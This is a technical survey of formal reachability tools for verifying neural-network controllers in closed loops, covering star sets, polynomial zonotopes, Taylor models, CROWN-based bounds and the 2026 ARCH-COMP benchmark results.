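NNV, from Vanderbilt University, passes star sets through the network layer by layer. A star set has a centre and coefficients like a zonotope, but the coefficients can have any linear constraints, not only limits of −1 and 1. With star sets, NNV can compute either exact sets or over-approximations (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*).

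For an exact result, NNV splits the star at each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. In the example loop, it would split [−1, 1] at zero. The controller is linear on each half, so the next states are exactly [−0.5, 0] and [0, 0.5]. Neither piece needs splitting again, because neither crosses zero. Realistic networks can need many more splits. According to Kochdumper and colleagues, v neurons whose inputs could have either sign can produce up to 2^v sets, and in a feedback loop the number grows from one period to the next. Early methods therefore merged the sets from time to time, often with a large loss of precision.

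The over-approximate version keeps one star and encloses each ReLU in a triangle. On [−1, 1], the graph of a ReLU runs from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and then to (1, 1), and the triangle with these corners is the smallest convex shape that contains it. A zonotope has to be symmetrical about its centre, so it encloses the graph in a parallelogram with twice the area. At x = 1 the triangle narrows to a point, so the star gives the ReLU's exact value there, while the zonotope allows anything from 0.5 to 1. With triangles, the radius of x(1) in the example loop is 0.5, the true value, and it continues to halve at later steps. Stars take more computation, because finding the range of a star requires solving a linear program, while finding the range of a zonotope only requires adding up the sizes of its segments.

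According to the *Neural Network Control Systems* page of its documentation, NNV accepts linear and nonlinear plants, each in discrete or continuous time, and hybrid plants that switch between modes. Users write a nonlinear plant as a short MATLAB function that returns the rates of change. They also set the control period and the number or size of the integration steps within it.

Stars work well for linear plants because a linear function maps one star exactly to another. NNV has no star-based method of its own for continuous nonlinear plants, so it passes them to CORA, a separate tool that computes their reachable sets with zonotopes. NNV must then convert the sets between stars and zonotopes, and a zonotope cannot represent the constraints that made the triangle precise. Ivanov and colleagues suspected that this kind of conversion enlarged NNV's sets for cruise control.

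### From Taylor models to zonotopes and back

JuliaReach similarly uses different methods for the plant and the network. Sasaki and colleagues describe how it analyses the plant with Taylor models and the network with zonotopes like those in the worked example. The user can set the degree of the Taylor models separately for time and for the state variables.

A Taylor model can describe curved sets, which a zonotope cannot. Suppose a plant's two state variables at the end of a period are s and s², where s depends on the starting state and lies between −1 and 1. The true set is part of a parabola. A zonotope can keep s but can only bound s² between 0 and 1, so the set becomes a rectangle. This rectangle includes the state (0, 1), which the plant never reaches, and the network analysis has to cover the controller's action there.

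A standard way to convert a Taylor model to a zonotope is to keep its linear terms as segments and enclose the rest in a box. With n state variables, the zonotope has 2n segments. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) mentions an interface of that size between plant and network tools, and says that it reduces the loss of precision from chaining tools. The paper's method avoids the interface by using one kind of symbolic zonotope for both the network and a discrete-time plant, which preserves linear dependence around the whole loop.

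Kochdumper and colleagues attribute JuliaReach's weaker results to the dependencies it loses in the conversion. Schilling, one of the paper's four authors, helps develop JuliaReach, so this explanation doesn't come only from competitors.

### Zonotopes with powers

CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, avoids the conversion by using polynomial zonotopes for both halves. In a polynomial zonotope, the coefficients can be multiplied together and raised to powers, so the parabola above is the pair (e, e²). A second group of independent coefficients, each appearing only once, holds the approximation errors.

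The network analysis replaces each neuron's activation with a quadratic polynomial, computes a tight enclosure of the polynomial's output set, and adds an error bound. For a ReLU on [−1, 1], the formula of Kochdumper and colleagues gives 0.25x² + 0.5x + 0.25. The ReLU is never above this parabola and at most 0.25 below it, so moving the parabola down by 0.125 gives an error bound of ±0.125, half that of the straight line. In the example loop, the squared terms from the two ReLUs cancel, so the next state is 0.5x ± 0.125, with a radius of 0.625 instead of 0.75.

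A straight line is sometimes more accurate than a parabola. If the input runs from −1 to 9, the same formula for the parabola leaves a total error range of about 1.87, compared with 0.9 for the straight line. Kochdumper and colleagues note that the formula loses accuracy on lopsided ranges like this, and suggest computing several approximations and keeping the one with the smallest error. Each layer also adds terms to the polynomial zonotope, so for deep networks they recommend merging small terms after each layer or using straight lines in some layers.

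After analyzing the network, CORA combines the set of states with the set of actions by matching the coefficients they share. This preserves the link between states and actions, which the usual Cartesian product loses by treating the two sets as unrelated. CORA then integrates the plant dynamics over the control period, holding each action constant.

Wang and colleagues put CORA among the tools that enclose only the range of the reachable set, rather than the function from starting state to current state. They reason that the coefficients of a polynomial zonotope are not the starting state's own variables. CORA still keeps track of which action goes with which current state, as the example loop requires. It does this through coefficients that the state and action share, even if no one can trace those coefficients back to the starting state.

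### Polynomials in the starting state

POLAR and its successor POLAR-Express use Taylor models for both the network and the plant, as Verisig 2.0 does. Each neuron's output is a polynomial in the system's starting state plus a remainder. The tools differ from Verisig 2.0 in how they approximate activations and handle the remainder.

POLAR can approximate an activation with either a Taylor series or a Bernstein polynomial. A Bernstein polynomial requires only that the activation be continuous, so POLAR, unlike Verisig 2.0, accepts ReLUs. For a smooth activation, POLAR passes the incoming Taylor model through both approximations and keeps the result with the smaller remainder. It compares the remainders, rather than the polynomials, because the polynomial that fits the activation more closely can still produce the larger remainder.

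POLAR-Express improved how the largest error is found when a Bernstein polynomial approximates a ReLU. The earlier method checked many sample points and added a safety margin, while POLAR-Express evaluates the polynomial only once, at zero. One evaluation is enough because a ReLU is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, and a Bernstein polynomial of a convex function is never below the function. The gap between them is widest at zero, where the ReLU has its corner. The tool then moves the polynomial down by half that gap.

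On [−1, 1], the Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 gives the same line and margin as the zonotope, and degree 2 gives the same parabola as CORA. Degree 4 reduces the margin from ±0.125 to about ±0.094, which gives the example loop a radius of 0.59 after one step. On an illustrative ReLU benchmark from Wang and colleagues, POLAR-Express took 1.8 seconds, compared with 7.1 for POLAR, and produced tighter sets.

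Tools store the remainder as a box, which can grow each time the set is rotated. If a square with sides of length 2 is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides of about 2.83. Rotating that box by another 45 degrees and boxing it again gives sides of 4, even though the original square would be upright again after both rotations, with sides of 2. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix, which can rotate a set in this way.

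POLAR postpones the boxing, a technique Wang and colleagues call symbolic remainders. It keeps the original box alongside the matrices that act on it, multiplies the matrices together, and computes an interval only when one is required. In the rotation example, the two matrices combine into a single turn of 90 degrees, and the box keeps its sides of 2. The technique applies to the linear part of each layer's calculation, so errors from the nonlinear terms still enter as intervals. Shrink wrapping in Verisig 2.0 addresses the same problem, but it replaces the set with a new one.

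### Linear bounds that keep the state

CROWN-Reach, developed at the University of Illinois, combines a fast network verifier with Flow*, the plant solver that Verisig also used. The verifier comes from the CROWN family of methods, which bound the network's output from below and above by linear functions of its input. Sasaki and colleagues report that the tool combines these bounds symbolically with Flow*'s Taylor models. Because the bounds on the action are functions of the state, the tool can substitute the state's Taylor model into them, which makes the action a polynomial in the same variables as the state.

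Wang and colleagues built a simpler combination for comparison, which uses α,β-CROWN and Flow* but passes only an interval of actions between them. CROWN-Reach uses closely related components and differs mainly in what it passes between them.

Keeping the linear functions also changes which bounds are best. For a ReLU whose input lies in [−1, 1], the upper line has to be 0.5x + 0.5, but the lower line can be any αx with α between 0 and 1. The choice of α tilts the bounds on the action in the example loop:

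| α | Bounds on the action | Largest action allowed | Radius of x(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25x ± 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5x ± 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −0.75x ± 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

With α = 0, the range of actions is exact, so this is the best choice for an open-loop query but the worst of the three for the closed loop. With α = 1, the range of actions is twice as wide as the true range, but the next state has its true radius of 0.5, because the excess occurs only at states where the plant equation cancels it. A network verifier that adjusts its slopes to get the tightest action bounds can therefore make the closed-loop result worse. It would have to adjust them for the next state instead, which requires the plant model.

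CROWN-Reach also uses branch and bound to split the set of states when the bounds are too loose, and searches for violations by sampling. It computes the network bounds on GPUs and can handle very large networks, but it computes the Taylor models on CPUs.

### A simulation of the bounds

immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, follows the edges of a set instead of its contents. If the plant has n state variables, the tool builds an "embedding system" with 2n variables, a lower and an upper bound for each. The upper bound on a variable rises at least as fast as the variable itself could when it is at that bound and the others are anywhere within theirs. No trajectory can then cross a bound, so one simulation of the embedding system gives a box around the reachable set at every moment. CROWN's linear bounds supply the range of the controller's actions.

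For a plant with a single state variable, the method can be exact because the highest trajectory always stays highest. With several variables, boxes cannot represent dependence between the variables. A newer algorithm in immrax uses polytopes, which are sets whose flat faces can point in any direction, and moves the faces according to a linear approximation of the system around a central trajectory.

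immrax has no sample-and-hold, and the example loop shows how much that can matter. Suppose the plant is ẋ = u with a control period of one second. Under sample-and-hold, the controller reads x, applies −0.5x for a full second and halves the state. If it reacts continuously, the equation is ẋ = −0.5x, and after one second the state is about 0.61 of its starting value. Both numbers are correct, but they describe different systems. immrax can also be differentiated from end to end, so engineers can use its bounds while training a controller.

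### Wide sets and Chebyshev polynomials

All methods that use polynomials depend on how well a polynomial matches a curve across its whole input range. A Taylor polynomial matches the curve at one point, usually the middle of the range, and becomes less accurate farther from that point. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) prove that this limits the width of the sets a Taylor-based tool can handle, however many terms it uses.

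The limit comes from the sigmoid's behaviour at complex inputs. The function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is smooth for every real z, but its denominator is zero at z = ±πi. A Taylor series around zero therefore converges only for inputs within a distance π of zero, and beyond that extra terms make the error larger. For σ(x/τ) the denominator is zero at ±πτi, so a curve ten times as steep allows a range only a tenth as wide. The limit is tightest when the range is centred on the steepest part of the curve, where a small change in the state has the most effect on the controller's decision.

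A Chebyshev polynomial matches the curve at points spread across the whole range. It needs more terms for a wider range, but no width is out of reach. Xie and Alanwar compare the largest errors for the sigmoid on [−4, 4], a range slightly wider than Taylor's limit:

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 0.00000000006 |

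The new method changes only the choice of polynomial in the polynomial-zonotope calculation, so any difference in the results must come from that choice. In closed-loop tests, it proved some properties that the Taylor version had left as "unknown".

Xie and Alanwar also describe cases where their method helps little. If the plant equations contain only sums and products, there is nothing to approximate, and the two versions give identical results. For sines, cosines and exponentials, the usable width at most doubles, so the sine and cosine terms in the competition's benchmarks would benefit only slightly. The theorem assumes smooth functions, so it does not cover the corner of a ReLU. The proofs also apply to a discrete-time version of the plant, which comes from a standard integration formula, and they do not account for that formula's error.

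The gain over the Taylor baseline is probably larger than it would be over the best existing tools. For sigmoid and tanh controllers, Kochdumper and colleagues found that a quadratic fitted by regression across the whole range usually gave a tighter result than a Taylor expansion. CORA already offers this regression fit, and POLAR already offers Bernstein polynomials. At degree 4, which Xie and Alanwar use in their experiments, the Chebyshev error in the table is a third of the Bernstein error but less than a twentieth of the Taylor error.

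### Dividing the initial set, and a controlled comparison

The older way to handle wide sets is to split them. In the example loop with zonotopes, one split at zero is enough. Each half then lies on one side of the ReLU's corner, where the straight-line approximation is exact, so the computed radius equals the true radius at every step. If the tool has dropped the link between state and action, splitting only delays the growth, as it did when the engineer used twenty pieces.

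Most published comparisons make it hard to judge how much dividing helps in practice. Kochdumper and colleagues report that CORA was significantly faster than every other tool, including POLAR, on all but two of their benchmarks. Wang and colleagues report that POLAR-Express was faster and tighter than six other tools, including CORA. Developers know how to tune their own tools, and the conditions also differ. Kochdumper and colleagues took the other tools' times from earlier papers so that each tool would have its own developers' settings, but those developers used different computers. The times for the two versions of Verisig also appear to be swapped in the row for one benchmark.

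Everett and colleagues ran a smaller but better controlled test. They compared their own method, Reach-LP, with the earlier Reach-SDP on the same computer, with the same plant and controller, and ran each with and without dividing the initial set. The plant was a double integrator with two state variables, and the controller was a small ReLU network. Reach-LP solves linear programs, while Reach-SDP solves semidefinite programs, which are harder to solve but give tighter bounds. The error is the computed box's area minus the area of the tightest box around sampled trajectories, divided by the area of that tightest box.

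| Method | Pieces | Time (s) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-SDP | 1 | 20.31 | 206 |
| Reach-SDP | 16 | 347.14 | 19.35 |
| Reach-LP | 1 | 0.63 | 848 |
| Reach-LP | 16 | 9.87 | 19.87 |

On the undivided set, Reach-SDP, the semidefinite method, was four times as precise as the linear method, Reach-LP, but took 32 times as long. With the set divided into sixteen pieces, the two were almost equally precise, and Reach-LP needed less than three per cent of the time. For this system, dividing the set was a far better use of computing time than switching to the more precise method. All four variants except Reach-LP on the undivided set proved that, over five steps, the system avoids one region and ends inside another. Everett and colleagues wrote the code for both methods, and they did not test the ellipsoids that Reach-SDP can also produce.

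A second test used deeper controllers, with up to ten hidden layers of five neurons each. Reach-LP's time on the undivided set rose only from 0.6 to 0.74 seconds, while Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds with ten layers.

The result depends on the small number of state variables. The sixteen pieces come from dividing the range of each of two variables into four. Dividing each range into four would produce 4,096 pieces for the six-variable cruise-control benchmark and about 16.8 million for a twelve-variable aeroplane model used as a competition benchmark. At 0.6 seconds per piece, the first would take about 40 minutes and the second nearly four months, even if the extra variables did not slow the analysis of each piece. Everett and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the initial set mainly when it is large and has few dimensions.

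Engineers can reduce the number of runs by splitting the ranges of only the variables that matter. In the cruise-control benchmark, both accelerations start at exactly zero, and the lead car's position has by far the widest range, 20 metres. Splitting that range into one-metre pieces takes twenty runs instead of thousands. Choosing the variable is harder when its effect depends on the controller. *Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* uses its symbols to guide the choice. A symbol that stands for one starting variable stays in the calculation around the loop, so engineers can see how much of the final set's width comes from that variable. CROWN-Reach relies more on hardware, analysing many pieces at once because they are independent.

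## Four tools on twelve control loops in the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition

The ARCH workshop's competition for neural network control systems runs all the tools on the same computer, which avoids one weakness of the developers' own comparisons, but each team still tunes its own tool. The competition began in 2019, and 2026 was its eighth edition. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues introduced the shared server in 2023 (*ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*). That year, teams ran CORA, JuliaReach and NNV on ten benchmarks.

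The line-up has changed every year since. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) added two benchmarks, a navigation task and a cart that balances a pole. Two tools also joined that year, CROWN-Reach and the statistical tool GoTube. immrax replaced GoTube in 2025. NNV took part in 2025 but not in 2026, which left CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The twelve benchmarks have stayed the same since 2024.

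### How the competition works

Each team packages its tool in a Docker image, a file that contains a program and everything it needs to run. The server runs the image automatically and returns the results. The server has a 64-core processor and almost a terabyte of memory, but its published specification lists no graphics processor. CROWN-Reach and immrax can both use one, so their times might be shorter on a machine that has one. Sasaki and colleagues point out that the programming language also affects the times.

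The developers choose the settings for each benchmark. CORA's team adjusted its parameters for all of them. JuliaReach's team lists how many pieces it divided the starting set into and an error tolerance for each analysis, from a billionth for the pendulums to 0.5 for a spacecraft. The reported times cover the final run, not the work of finding these settings. The organisers describe the event as a "friendly competition" and do not rank the tools.

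### The results

The table gives each tool's result on the full starting set, with the time in seconds. A tick means "verified", a cross means "falsified", a question mark means "unknown", and a dash means the team reported no result. VerticalCAS is set aside here because the tools' results on it agree wherever they use the same pilot model.

| Control loop | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax (continuous feedback) |
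|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | ✓ 3.2 | ✓ 2.9 | ✓ 0.5 | ✓ 0.1 |
| Cart with rotating arm, ReLU | ✓ 9.0 | ✓ 2.9 | ✓ 66 | – |
| Cart with rotating arm, tanh | ✓ 2.4 | ✓ 5.9 | ✓ 0.1 | ✓ 0.04 |
| Cart with rotating arm, sigmoid | ✓ 4.7 | ✓ 7.1 | ✓ 0.1 | ✓ 0.04 |
| Unicycle | ✓ 8.0 | ✓ 10.5 | ✓ 7.1 | – |
| Single pendulum | ✓ 4.1 | ✓ 0.6 | ✓ 4.1 | ✗ 0.03 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | ? | ✓ 67 | ✓ 825 | – |
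| Double pendulum, "more robust" | ✗ 5.6 | ✗ 1.2 | ✗ 0.4 | – |
| Aeroplane | ✗ 6.8 | ✗ 6.1 | ✗ 1.9 | – |
| Attitude control | ✓ 5.2 | ✓ 3.2 | ✓ 7.2 | ✗ in table, ✓ in text |
| Quadrotor | ✓ 33 | ✓ 3,466 | ? | – |
| Spacecraft docking | ? | – | ? | – |
| Navigation, ordinary training | ✓ 412 | ✓ 135 | ? | – |
| Navigation, trained with sets | ✓ 2.3 | ✓ 22 | ✓ 7.6 | ✓ 33 |
| CartPole | ? | ? | – | – |

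CROWN-Reach settled thirteen of these fifteen problems, CORA twelve and JuliaReach eleven. At least two of the three tools gave the same result on each of the thirteen. This is stronger evidence than a single tool's result, because the tools use different software to integrate the differential equations, so a programming error in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

The original tables mark partial results inconsistently. CORA's proof for a smaller CartPole starting set appears as a tick with an asterisk, while JuliaReach's proofs for smaller quadrotor and docking starting sets appear as question marks. The table above counts all three as unknown.

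Showing a violation (a cross) takes much less work than proving safety (a tick), because one bad trajectory is enough. The aeroplane has twelve state variables, yet every tool that tried it found a violation within seven seconds. JuliaReach's team started from the highest value of every variable, and the aeroplane drifted too far sideways within seven control periods. This benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well the tools prove safety in twelve dimensions. CORA and JuliaReach also compute a set around the violating trajectory, because an ordinary simulation has numerical errors.

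The names of the double-pendulum controllers are misleading. The "more robust" controller fails and the "less robust" one passes, but they have different requirements. The first must keep all four variables between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds, while the second must keep them between −1.7 and 2 for a full second.

Little changed between 2025 and 2026 except JuliaReach's speed. Its developers rewrote their Taylor-model software, which cut the time for the double pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. The same proof had taken 25 minutes in 2024, and Sasaki and colleagues explain that changes to the Julia compiler had since slowed the old code.

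### Wide starting sets

The quadrotor benchmark shows the differences between the tools most clearly. Each component of the quadrotor's initial position and velocity can be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, so six of its twelve state variables are uncertain. A network with three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons adjusts the controls every 0.1 seconds. Over a five-second horizon, it must bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there.

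CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes, after dividing the starting set into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 1,024 pieces. Dividing the range of each of the six variables into eight would have made 262,144 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the property only when each variable started between −0.004 and 0.004. Covering the full starting set with pieces of that size would take a trillion runs, or about 300,000 years if each run took ten seconds and they were done one after another.

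CORA's polynomial zonotopes plausibly explain its advantage. The quadrotor's equations multiply velocities by sines and cosines, and CORA can keep such nonlinear dependence from one period to the next. But the competition does not isolate this cause, and CORA's own time on the quadrotor fell from 215 seconds in 2024 to 30 seconds in 2025 on the same hardware.

The "less robust" double pendulum reverses the order. CROWN-Reach proved the property in 67 seconds with 225 pieces, and JuliaReach in 825 seconds with 72, while CORA returned "unknown" after less than six seconds. CORA can also divide sets, and its team did so for one of the navigation controllers. CORA's result on the pendulum may therefore reflect how much computation the team chose to use as well as what the method can prove.

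A controller's activations also affect how finely a tool has to divide the starting set. For the cart with a rotating arm, JuliaReach needed 240 pieces for the ReLU controller but didn't have to divide the set for the two smooth ones. NNV, whose star sets suit ReLUs, had the opposite difficulty in 2025. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report 384 and 768 pieces for the smooth controllers but mention no division for the ReLU one. NNV would probably have done better on a benchmark set with more ReLU controllers.

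### Docking and CartPole

No tool has proved the docking benchmark for its full starting set. A spacecraft approaches another one and has to obey a speed limit that becomes lower as the distance shrinks:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance,

in metres and seconds. The equations of motion are linear, and the controller has two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons. It acts once a second for 40 seconds.

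Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this requirement, the only nonlinear one in the competition (speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares). That explanation seems incomplete. JuliaReach proved the same requirement after its developers halved the range of starting velocities, so the tool can check it. CORA's team reports that its computed set "explodes over time", and the nonlinearity of the speed limit doesn't affect how that set grows.

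The starting set leaves almost no margin below the speed limit. The spacecraft can start 70 metres away in each of two directions while moving at 0.28 m/s in each. Its speed is then 0.396 m/s, and the limit at that distance is 0.403 m/s. Even a small over-approximation of the speed near this corner would exceed the limit. With JuliaReach's halved velocities, the highest starting speed is 0.198 m/s, less than half the limit.

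CartPole is difficult because the computed set of reachable states has to shrink a great deal, while each control decision adds some error to it. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the property covers ten seconds, so a proof has to cover 500 decisions. The cart's position and the pole's angle start anywhere within 0.1 of zero. For the last two seconds, they and the pole's angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero.

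CORA proved the property after its team reduced the range of each of the four starting variables to 40 per cent. That covers about 2.6 per cent of the original set's volume and took 227 seconds. CROWN-Reach could not decide the full problem. (The 2026 results call this benchmark "Balancing", but the 2024 results list a matching entry under CartPole.)

In 2024, GoTube reported the full CartPole problem as verified in 40 seconds. It encloses sampled trajectories in a tube and calculates the confidence that the tube contains all the others. Each tube is computed independently of the one before it, so errors do not build up. But GoTube's team ran it at 90 per cent confidence, a much weaker guarantee than a sound proof. For docking, it too needed a smaller starting set.

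### Training a controller that is easier to verify

The navigation benchmark has two controllers for the same task and plant, which differ only in how they were trained. A robot starts near the point (3, 3) and has to reach a square around the origin after six seconds without touching an obstacle. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs and act every 0.2 seconds. One was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights using individual states. The other was trained with a method that represents uncertainty about a state as a set and adjusts the weights using the whole set.

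| Tool | Ordinary controller | Controller trained with sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s, recursive splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | Could not verify | 7.6 s |
| NNV (2025) | Could not verify | 405 s |

CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that both controllers satisfy the requirement. The difference in time therefore comes from how hard each controller is to verify, which an engineer who only simulated them might not notice. A network trained on individual states can respond sharply to small changes in the state. Uncertainty about the state then leads to a wider range of actions, which widens the next set of states. Training on whole sets can penalise this widening directly.

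The size of the effect suggests that changing the controller can help more than improving the verifier. CORA left the ordinary controller undecided in 2024 and verified it in 423 seconds in 2025. Another year of development reduced the time only to 412 seconds. The same version of CORA verified the other controller 181 times faster.

The factor of 181 may overstate the benefit of training with sets. Researchers who develop CORA also developed this training method, and the ratio for CROWN-Reach is only six. The method also helped JuliaReach and NNV, which could verify only the controller trained with sets. But the comparison covers one pair of networks on one task. It also does not measure how well each controller drives, for example how directly it reaches the goal, so the controller that is easier to verify may drive worse.

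### Why immrax falsifies the single pendulum

immrax reports a violation for the single pendulum, while CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verify it. These results do not contradict each other, because immrax analyses a different system. The benchmark specifies sample-and-hold, with a new torque every 0.05 seconds, but immrax assumes continuous feedback.

The pendulum starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright and may be moving further away at up to 0.2 radians per second. From 0.5 to 1 second after the start, its angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian. When immrax's developers simulated it with continuous feedback from the largest starting angle and velocity, its angle was still above 1 radian after half a second.

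A controller can do worse when it reacts instantly. In the continuous-time version of the example loop, a state of 1 falls to 0.5 in one second under sample-and-hold but only to about 0.61 under continuous feedback. The controller would therefore meet a requirement to be below 0.55 by then only under sample-and-hold. The held action was computed from an earlier state, further from zero, so it pushes harder than the action the network would choose now. The same effect probably helps the pendulum return in time.

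Delay can also turn a safe controller into an unsafe one. Suppose the controller in the example loop applied −2.5x instead. Under continuous feedback, the state would in one second shrink to about 8 per cent of its starting value. Under sample-and-hold, it would become −1.5 times its starting value and keep growing in size, because the controller overshoots zero every time. A proof for continuous feedback therefore does not cover a digital controller unless someone also bounds the effect of the delay.

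This also applies to immrax's other results. It verified cruise control, two controllers for the cart with a rotating arm, and the navigation controller trained with sets. The other tools verified the same four under sample-and-hold, so the difference in controller timing did not change the outcome. But immrax's short run times, such as 0.04 seconds for the cart, are for a different mathematical problem.

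The pendulum controller also seems to pass only narrowly, since a delay of at most 0.05 seconds is enough to change the result. The benchmark was harder in 2023, when the starting angle could be as large as 1.2 radians. The 2024 edition reduced this limit to 1.175.

The 2026 report gives conflicting results for immrax on attitude control, in which a network steers the rotation of a rigid body. The table of immrax's results lists the benchmark as falsified, and the discussion cites it as a case where continuous feedback can change the outcome. But immrax's developers write in the same report that they "were able to verify the benchmark". The 2025 report has the same contradiction.

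The benchmark's description may have caused the confusion, because it states that the system should not reach an unsafe set but then gives the aim as showing that this specification does not hold. The other three tools report that it does hold. immrax's developers present a failing simulation for the pendulum but none for attitude control, so the text is more likely to be right than the table. Without a counterexample or a corrected table, the result should not count as evidence about timing.

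### Small networks in long loops

The controllers are small by the standards of network verification. None has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the aeroplane benchmark has the most inputs and outputs, with twelve and six. Sasaki and colleagues note that tools can analyse some much larger networks in isolation. They suggest that the repeated interaction between network and plant makes the closed loop harder to analyse, and that frequent control steps add to the over-approximation.

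A small controller can become a large verification problem because a proof has to pass through the whole network at every decision. The cruise controller has five layers of 20 neurons and makes 50 decisions, so its proof has to pass through 250 layers, with a piece of the cars' motion after every fifth one. The quadrotor's proof has to pass through 150 layers of 64 neurons.

Network size alone is a poor predictor of verification difficulty. Three tools verified the unicycle's 500-neuron controller in about ten seconds or less, while CROWN-Reach took almost an hour on the quadrotor's 192-neuron controller. The unicycle starts from a much smaller set, 0.05 wide in each direction, and has four state variables instead of the quadrotor's twelve.

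### Benchmarks chosen by the entrants

The participants select the benchmarks in an online forum open to anyone. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that agreeing on a set required compromises and that the choice may favour some tools. However, the participants have kept docking and CartPole, which none of the current tools can solve in full, so they have not simply removed the problems that make their tools look weak. The organisers also publish the code, so outsiders can repeat the runs.

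The results can therefore show that a particular tool, with particular settings, can prove a stated property of a stated model. If the benchmarks and hardware stay the same each year, they can also show whether a tool has become faster. They cannot show how often a tool would succeed on a new controller, because the developers know all twelve problems in advance and can tune their tools for each one. The results also do not cover the whole field, since POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 did not take part in 2026. A missing result may mean that a team failed or that it never tried.

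Agreement between tools also cannot reveal a mistake in the problem they all received. For the cart with a rotating arm, the written description gives the sigmoid controller's action as 11 times the network's output, but CROWN-Reach's team noted in 2024 that the competition actually used 22 times the output minus one half. If the output lies between 0 and 1, as a sigmoid's does, the controller can push the arm in only one direction under the written formula, but in both directions under the other. The 2026 report's description still gives the old formula.

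Sasaki and colleagues propose harder benchmarks for future editions, with larger networks and more complex plants. Withholding a few until the teams have fixed their settings would also test how well the tools work on systems their developers have not seen.

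## How α,β-CROWN and CLIPPER take the dynamics into the network verifier

CROWN-Reach bounds the controller with a network verifier and leaves the differential equations to a second tool. In a tutorial from May 2026, Li and colleagues argue that a discrete-time loop does not need the second tool. Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, can bound any function written as a graph of supported operations, and the step function of an environment model can usually be written this way. The user can code the step function together with the controller and check properties of the next state instead of the action.

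### One step of the loop as a graph

A computation graph breaks a function into elementary operations, such as additions and ReLUs. Each node performs one operation, and arrows carry the results from node to node. In the graph for the example loop, the state x passes through the controller's two ReLUs, and the final node adds the controller's output to x. This addition is the whole environment model, and the verifier treats it like any other node.

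The supported operations include ordinary arithmetic, powers, roots, exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions and the usual network layers. These cover the drag term in the cruise-control benchmark and the unicycle's sines and cosines. The inverse tangent is also supported, which Flow* lacked when Ivanov and colleagues verified their racing car.

A computation graph cannot contain a cycle, so it cannot directly represent a feedback loop that runs forever. The user can either unroll the loop for a fixed number of steps or find a condition on a single step that guarantees the desired behavior over all steps.

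### Bounding the next state

α,β-CROWN replaces each nonlinear node with a linear relaxation, a pair of linear functions that enclose it. Suppose the unicycle's speed s lies between 1 and 2 and the cosine c of its heading lies between 0.5 and 1. One valid pair for their product is

0.5s + c − 0.5 ≤ s·c ≤ 0.5s + 2c − 1.

At the midpoint of the ranges, the true product is 1.125 and the bounds are 1.0 and 1.25. Halving both ranges cuts the gap at the midpoint to a quarter.

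The verifier then combines these bounds by working backwards from the output to the input. To get an upper bound, it replaces a node that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and a node that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. In the example loop,

x(1) = x − 0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x).

The first ReLU has a negative coefficient, so the verifier uses its lower line, αx, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The second has a positive coefficient, so the verifier uses its upper line, −0.5x + 0.5. The result is

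x(1) ≤ (0.75 − 0.5α)·x + 0.25.

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5α. The lower bound is symmetric, so the computed radius is 1 − 0.5α.

The "α" in the tool's name refers to these slopes. Every choice of slope is sound, so the verifier can adjust the slopes by gradient descent. Here the radius falls by 0.5 for each unit increase in α, so gradient descent raises α to 1, which gives the exact radius of 0.5.

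If the graph ended at the controller's output, gradient descent would choose α = 0, the worst slope for the closed loop. Adding the environment model to the graph makes gradient descent optimize α for the closed loop.

The bounds also pass through a second copy of the step. Since x(1) lies in [−0.5, 0.5], setting α = 1 again gives x(2) ≤ 0.25·x(1) + 0.125. Substituting the bound on x(1) gives x(2) ≤ 0.0625x + 0.1875. At x = 1 this bound equals 0.25, the true radius after two steps.

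### Dividing the box

When the bounds are inconclusive, α,β-CROWN divides the box of inputs and bounds each piece again. It can cut the longest side, but Li and colleagues usually prefer to multiply each side's length by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and cut the side with the largest product. Suppose a cruise-control bound changes by 1 for each metre of the lead car's position and by 5 for each m/s of its speed. If the position varies by 20 metres within the box and the speed by 0.2 m/s, the products are 20 and 1, so the verifier cuts the box along the position.

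One pass through the graph takes about as much computation as one gradient calculation, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces of the box of states at once. Before attempting a proof, α,β-CROWN searches for a violation by gradient descent from many starting points, since a single counterexample makes it unnecessary to attempt one. The "β" in the name refers to a second kind of division, which splits a neuron's input range instead of the box of states.

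### A single step that covers all time

A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number, rather like an energy, that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If every step away from the target lowers it enough, the system must approach the target. The condition that Li and colleagues verify is

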